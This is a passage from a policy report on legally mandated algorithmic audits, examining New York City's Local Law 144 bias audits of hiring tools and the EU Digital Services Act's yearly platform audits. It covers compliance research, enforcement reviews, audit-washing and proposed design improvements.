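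An independent re-audit can rely on the organisation for some of the work. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The city could repeat such tests every few months. But Lighthouse Reports had to trust the city's totals, so contracted auditors using the same arrangement should have the right to inspect a random sample of the underlying records.

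## What legally required audits have delivered

Most audits are voluntary. Two laws now require audits and make the results public: New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers the largest online platforms.

### What New York City requires

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the law allows the use of such a tool in hiring or promotion only if an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

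The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the result. The law makes employers responsible for the audit because the city can regulate employers within its borders more easily than software companies elsewhere. But most employers rent these tools from vendors and often can't give an auditor the vendor's data.

If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios from the selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor uses the "scoring rate", the share of each group scoring above the median for the whole sample. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for every combination of the two, but may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

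The scoring rate can hide a large disparity, because few employers invite everyone above the median. These figures are invented:

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | |
| Scored above the median | 260 (52%) | 240 (48%) | 0.92 |
| Scored in the top 100 and got an interview | 70 (14%) | 30 (6%) | 0.43 |

The employer would publish 0.92, although Group B's applicants were less than half as likely to get an interview.

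The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. Auditors don't have to examine age, disability or pregnancy, or check whether the tool rejects qualified people. Galdón-Clavell adds that the law covers the tool but not the hiring process around it, so an audit like the one in Barcelona would go well beyond what New York requires.

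### Why a missing report proves little

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a jobseeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

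Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know whether about 95% of employers were breaking the law. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 30% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 40% can decide that the law doesn't apply. A competitor that uses the same software but gives its score the most weight would need an audit.

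The researchers list seven reasons a student might have found nothing. The right-hand column gives a rough interpretation of what each reason would mean legally.

| Possible reason | Would it be a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
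| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but is withholding it | Yes, if it is still using the tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No |
| It has posted the documents where few people would look | Probably, because the summary must be easy to find |

The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Galdón-Clavell cites the study as showing that 5% of *covered* employers had posted audits, but the researchers could not establish how many employers were covered. Their sample also came largely from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops, warehouses or restaurants.

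Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers had avoided the tools altogether. Avoiding them might protect applicants from a biased tool or return them to biased recruiters, whose decisions no law requires anyone to audit.

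The reports that employers published were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and several of them had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer took down a report that showed low ratios for two groups, though perhaps only because it had stopped using the tool.

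Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. The fine for withholding them is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio of 0.60 could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination claim that costs far more.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to November 2024. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register and some employers overwrite last year's audit with the new one. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit.

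In this collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.80. This share can be much higher than the earlier count of nine low ratios in 386 would suggest, because each audit can contain many ratios. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial categories and every combination of the two has 23. If each ratio independently had a 3% chance of being below 0.80, about half of all such audits would still contain a low one. Some low ratios will also reflect chance in small groups, so the 53% doesn't mean that half the tools are biased.

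The high ratios are no more reliable, because 83% of the audits were missing some applicants' sex or race, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio would be if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them all.

By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

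A reader often can't tell whose applicants an audit describes. The law lets an employer use data pooled from several companies with the same tool, so the audit it publishes may include few or none of its own decisions. DCI Consulting Group's reports on HireVue tools for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appear to include results from the same calculations. In 62% of audits, the researchers couldn't identify which jobs the employer used the tool for. The Pymetrics study found that pooling positions can hide disparities in particular jobs, which is why Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, warned employers not to read too much into a pass.

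If there are too few real decisions, auditors may use "test data", as they did in 16% of the reports. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random-number function. That test would show the same lack of bias for any tool, because the scores don't depend on the tool.

Under the law's definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, yet 54% of audits included one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In some tables, the selection rate didn't equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that stopped using its tool wouldn't need one.

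### The city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP had relied mainly on complaints, but its website didn't explain clearly how to make one. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

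DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

These 17 problems are possible violations that DCWP has not confirmed. The review covered 32 companies, all of which had published something. It therefore left out any company that ignored the law completely, and it can't show how common violations are.

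DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to track complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement anyway. They work for DCI, which sells these audits and would benefit.

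According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has since gained more money, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. This is a forecast about enforcement and gives little information on how many employers have been penalised for skipping an audit.

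New York City has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. It doesn't change what private employers have to audit or publish.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act goes further than New York's law. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates them by name, so a company can't decide for itself that the audit requirement doesn't apply.

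Article 37 of the Act requires each of these companies to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors examine whether the company has met its duties, which include assessing the risks its service creates, protecting minors and explaining its recommendations. The Act guarantees that the fee doesn't depend on the result, a term other auditors have to negotiate in their contracts, but the company still chooses its auditor.

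The auditors can give a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion. If they can't reach an opinion on some part of the audit, they have to explain why. Unless the opinion is positive, they must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has one month to adopt a written report on how it will carry them out. It can reject a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures. The company sends the audit report and its response to the Commission and later publishes both, usually with confidential passages removed.

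A negative opinion doesn't in itself establish that a company broke the law. The Commission decides that, and can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### How auditors tested the same duties

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four of the first-round audit reports that platforms published in late 2024. The accountancy firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its rival KPMG audited TikTok. The comparison covered three duties that depend on how algorithms behave.

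| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Couldn't determine whether the settings had worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating it |
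| Allow no targeting by sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could choose only from an approved list | Noted that contracts made others responsible for the data in a campaign | Tested whether the system blocked advertisements with banned keywords |

The first row shows how much the choice of test matters. If a settings page were easy to find but had no effect on what people see, Facebook and Instagram could still pass the test EY applied to them, but YouTube could not pass the one EY applied to it. Both tests came from EY, so differences between audit firms can't explain the gap.

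The third row has a similar problem. An advertiser who can't select "people with diabetes" may still reach them by selecting people interested in glucose monitors. Checking keywords, menu options or a contract would miss this.

KPMG, TikTok's auditor, was the most open about what it couldn't establish, and it gave TikTok negative conclusions on those points. The other platforms' auditors gave positive conclusions on evidence that looks no stronger. Auditors and their clients could learn from this that admitting doubt leads to worse audit results. But KPMG may also have been right to refuse a positive opinion without evidence for the whole period, in which case the other reports were too generous.

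Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. The four reports and three duties they examined are also a small part of the whole system. Platforms have to repeat the audits every year, so later rounds may have improved on these methods.

The Act's auditing rules explain some of the variation. They require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but they don't specify how accurately a platform must recognise minors or how much a setting must change the recommendations. Like the DNA standard ASB 018, they specify what auditors must cover but let auditors decide what counts as a failure.

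### Why methods for financial controls struggle

The first audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of historical financial accounts. Its methods come from financial auditing. Auditors inspect records, watch a procedure, question staff, get confirmation from third parties, or repeat a procedure themselves.

These methods suit controls such as a company's rule that two managers must approve every payment above €10,000. An auditor can read the rule, watch an approval and try to make a payment with one signature. If the control works in March, it will probably work in June unless someone changes it.

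A recommender system gives much less assurance of this kind. It learns from new behaviour, the company tests different versions on different users, and two people who choose the same setting may get different results. KPMG couldn't get enough evidence about all the changes to TikTok's system during the audit period, and watching the setting work once would not have provided it.

A platform's own explanations can also mislead auditors. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who relied on these explanations to check TikTok's transparency would be assuming they are accurate, which is what the audit should test.

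The researchers want simulated accounts to supplement the traditional methods. In their example, one set of accounts simulates users aged 14 to 17, and another simulates users aged 18 to 25 with the same interests. The accounts watch videos for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the auditors count the advertisements that match each account's interests. If the minors' accounts don't see significantly fewer matching advertisements than the adults' accounts, the researchers would conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

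That rule needs revision before anyone uses it to accuse a company. With only a few accounts, even a large difference might not be statistically significant, so a platform that obeys the law could fail. The rule could also pass a platform that profiles minors half as much as adults, although the Act bans all profiling of minors for advertising. It would be better to compare minors' accounts with one another. Auditors could give the accounts different viewing histories, have them all watch the same videos, and check whether each account's advertisements match its history.

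The researchers acknowledge that simulated accounts have other weaknesses, including unrealistic behaviour and poor replicability. They work at the Kempelen Institute, which develops tests using such accounts, so they have an interest in the tests being used more widely. But they don't propose replacing the accountants, who are better placed to examine security, staffing and governance.

The Commission can act without waiting for an audit. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, partly over the paid blue checkmark. It had opened the investigation two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit. The fine shows that the Commission is willing to enforce the Act, but it doesn't show that the audits helped.

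### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will apply to many of the systems that auditors care about most, including those used in hiring. It classes these systems as high-risk and requires their developers to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and monitor the systems after they go on sale. Barcelona's auditors would have benefited from such documentation and logs.

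Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must also complete a "conformity assessment", which, like an audit, compares the system with stated requirements. But developers of hiring tools can do this themselves. An outside body must take part mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. An assessment by the team that built the hiring tool isn't an audit in the sense used here, even if it is thorough.

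These duties were to apply from August 2026. Galdón-Clavell reports that a package of changes agreed in May 2026 moved the deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of what the duties achieve.

### Audit-washing and the case for weak mandates

Critics of mandatory audits worry most about audit-washing, in which a company uses an audit to make its system look fairer than the audit has shown it to be. New York's law makes this easy. An employer that meets every requirement can say that its tool has had an independent bias audit, and few applicants will know that the tool could not have failed, whatever the audit found. When the law took effect, some journalists reported that companies would have to prove their software was free of bias.

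Gerchick and colleagues found employers, vendors and auditors making similar claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the same report didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

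Supporters argue that even a weak mandate produces records, experienced auditors and something for a regulator to enforce. Good evidence supports the first two. Before the law, hardly any employer published selection rates by race. By late 2024, researchers could compare 116 audits by 11 known auditors and put the results in a public dataset. In Europe, likewise, outsiders can criticise EY's tests because the Act made YouTube and Meta publish them.

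The records have also indirectly helped enforcement. The 32 companies that DCWP and the Comptroller reviewed came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, who had searched for the published audits. Without those audits, the Comptroller would have had nothing to compare with DCWP's conclusions.

This defence works better for the Digital Services Act than for Local Law 144. Every designated platform has to publish, so critics can see the bad reports as well as the good ones. In New York, the records come from employers that chose to treat the law as binding, and they are the most exposed to criticism and lawsuits. If that continues, a cautious company would be sensible to publish nothing and argue that its tool isn't covered.

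Neither side can show what happened to applicants. Nobody knows how many employers used these tools before the law, how biased the tools were or which ones changed. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

### Which design features the evidence favours

The two laws differ on most of the points that caused trouble:

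| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies? | The employer | The Commission |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The employer | The platform |
| Who chooses the test? | The law sets the calculation, and auditors have some choice of data | Mostly the auditor |
| What result counts as a failure? | None | Failure to meet a duty, as the auditor interprets it |
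| Where can people find the report? | Somewhere on the employer's website | On the platform's website, with a copy sent to the Commission |
| What must follow a bad result? | Nothing | A written response within a month |

The strongest case is for no longer letting organisations decide for themselves whether the audit law covers them. That discretion is the main reason researchers can't measure compliance in New York, and it weakens the rest of the law. A city can't designate thousands of employers one by one, but it could require every employer that uses hiring software to register it, including those that think they are exempt. Exempt employers would state how much weight they give the tool's output. Officials could then check a sample, and a missing audit would be evidence of non-compliance unless the employer had claimed an exemption.

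A public register of audits would be cheap and would have saved researchers hundreds of hours. Gerchick and colleagues recommend one, along with standard formats and a ban on overwriting old reports. They also want employers to register an audit before using a tool. That would let the regulator see which employers are late without waiting for a complaint, which matters in a city where three-quarters of test calls were misrouted.

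Auditors also need more detailed instructions about tests under both laws. New York prescribes a formula but allows unsuitable data, so an auditor can apply the formula correctly to random numbers. The European rules contain broad questions and let auditors choose tests that vary widely in difficulty. A better rule for hiring tools would require results for each type of job at the cut-off the employer actually uses, with the effect of missing data shown beside every ratio. For platforms, the Commission could require auditors to measure each setting's effect on recommendations several times a year.

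There is less evidence about what should follow a bad result. The European rule requiring platforms to respond looks better than New York's law, which requires no response, but the comparison of first-round audits did not cover whether platforms carried out the recommendations. A fixed pass mark would give New York's audits consequences, but it might also give employers another reason to hide them. It would therefore make sense to improve coverage and enforcement before setting one.

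The evidence is weakest on who should choose and pay the auditor. Both laws leave this to the audited organisation, and Solarova and colleagues warn that auditors may depend on the platforms that hire them. That is plausible, but without a similar law under which a regulator appoints the auditors, nobody can say how many of the weak tests came from this dependence and how many from vague rules.
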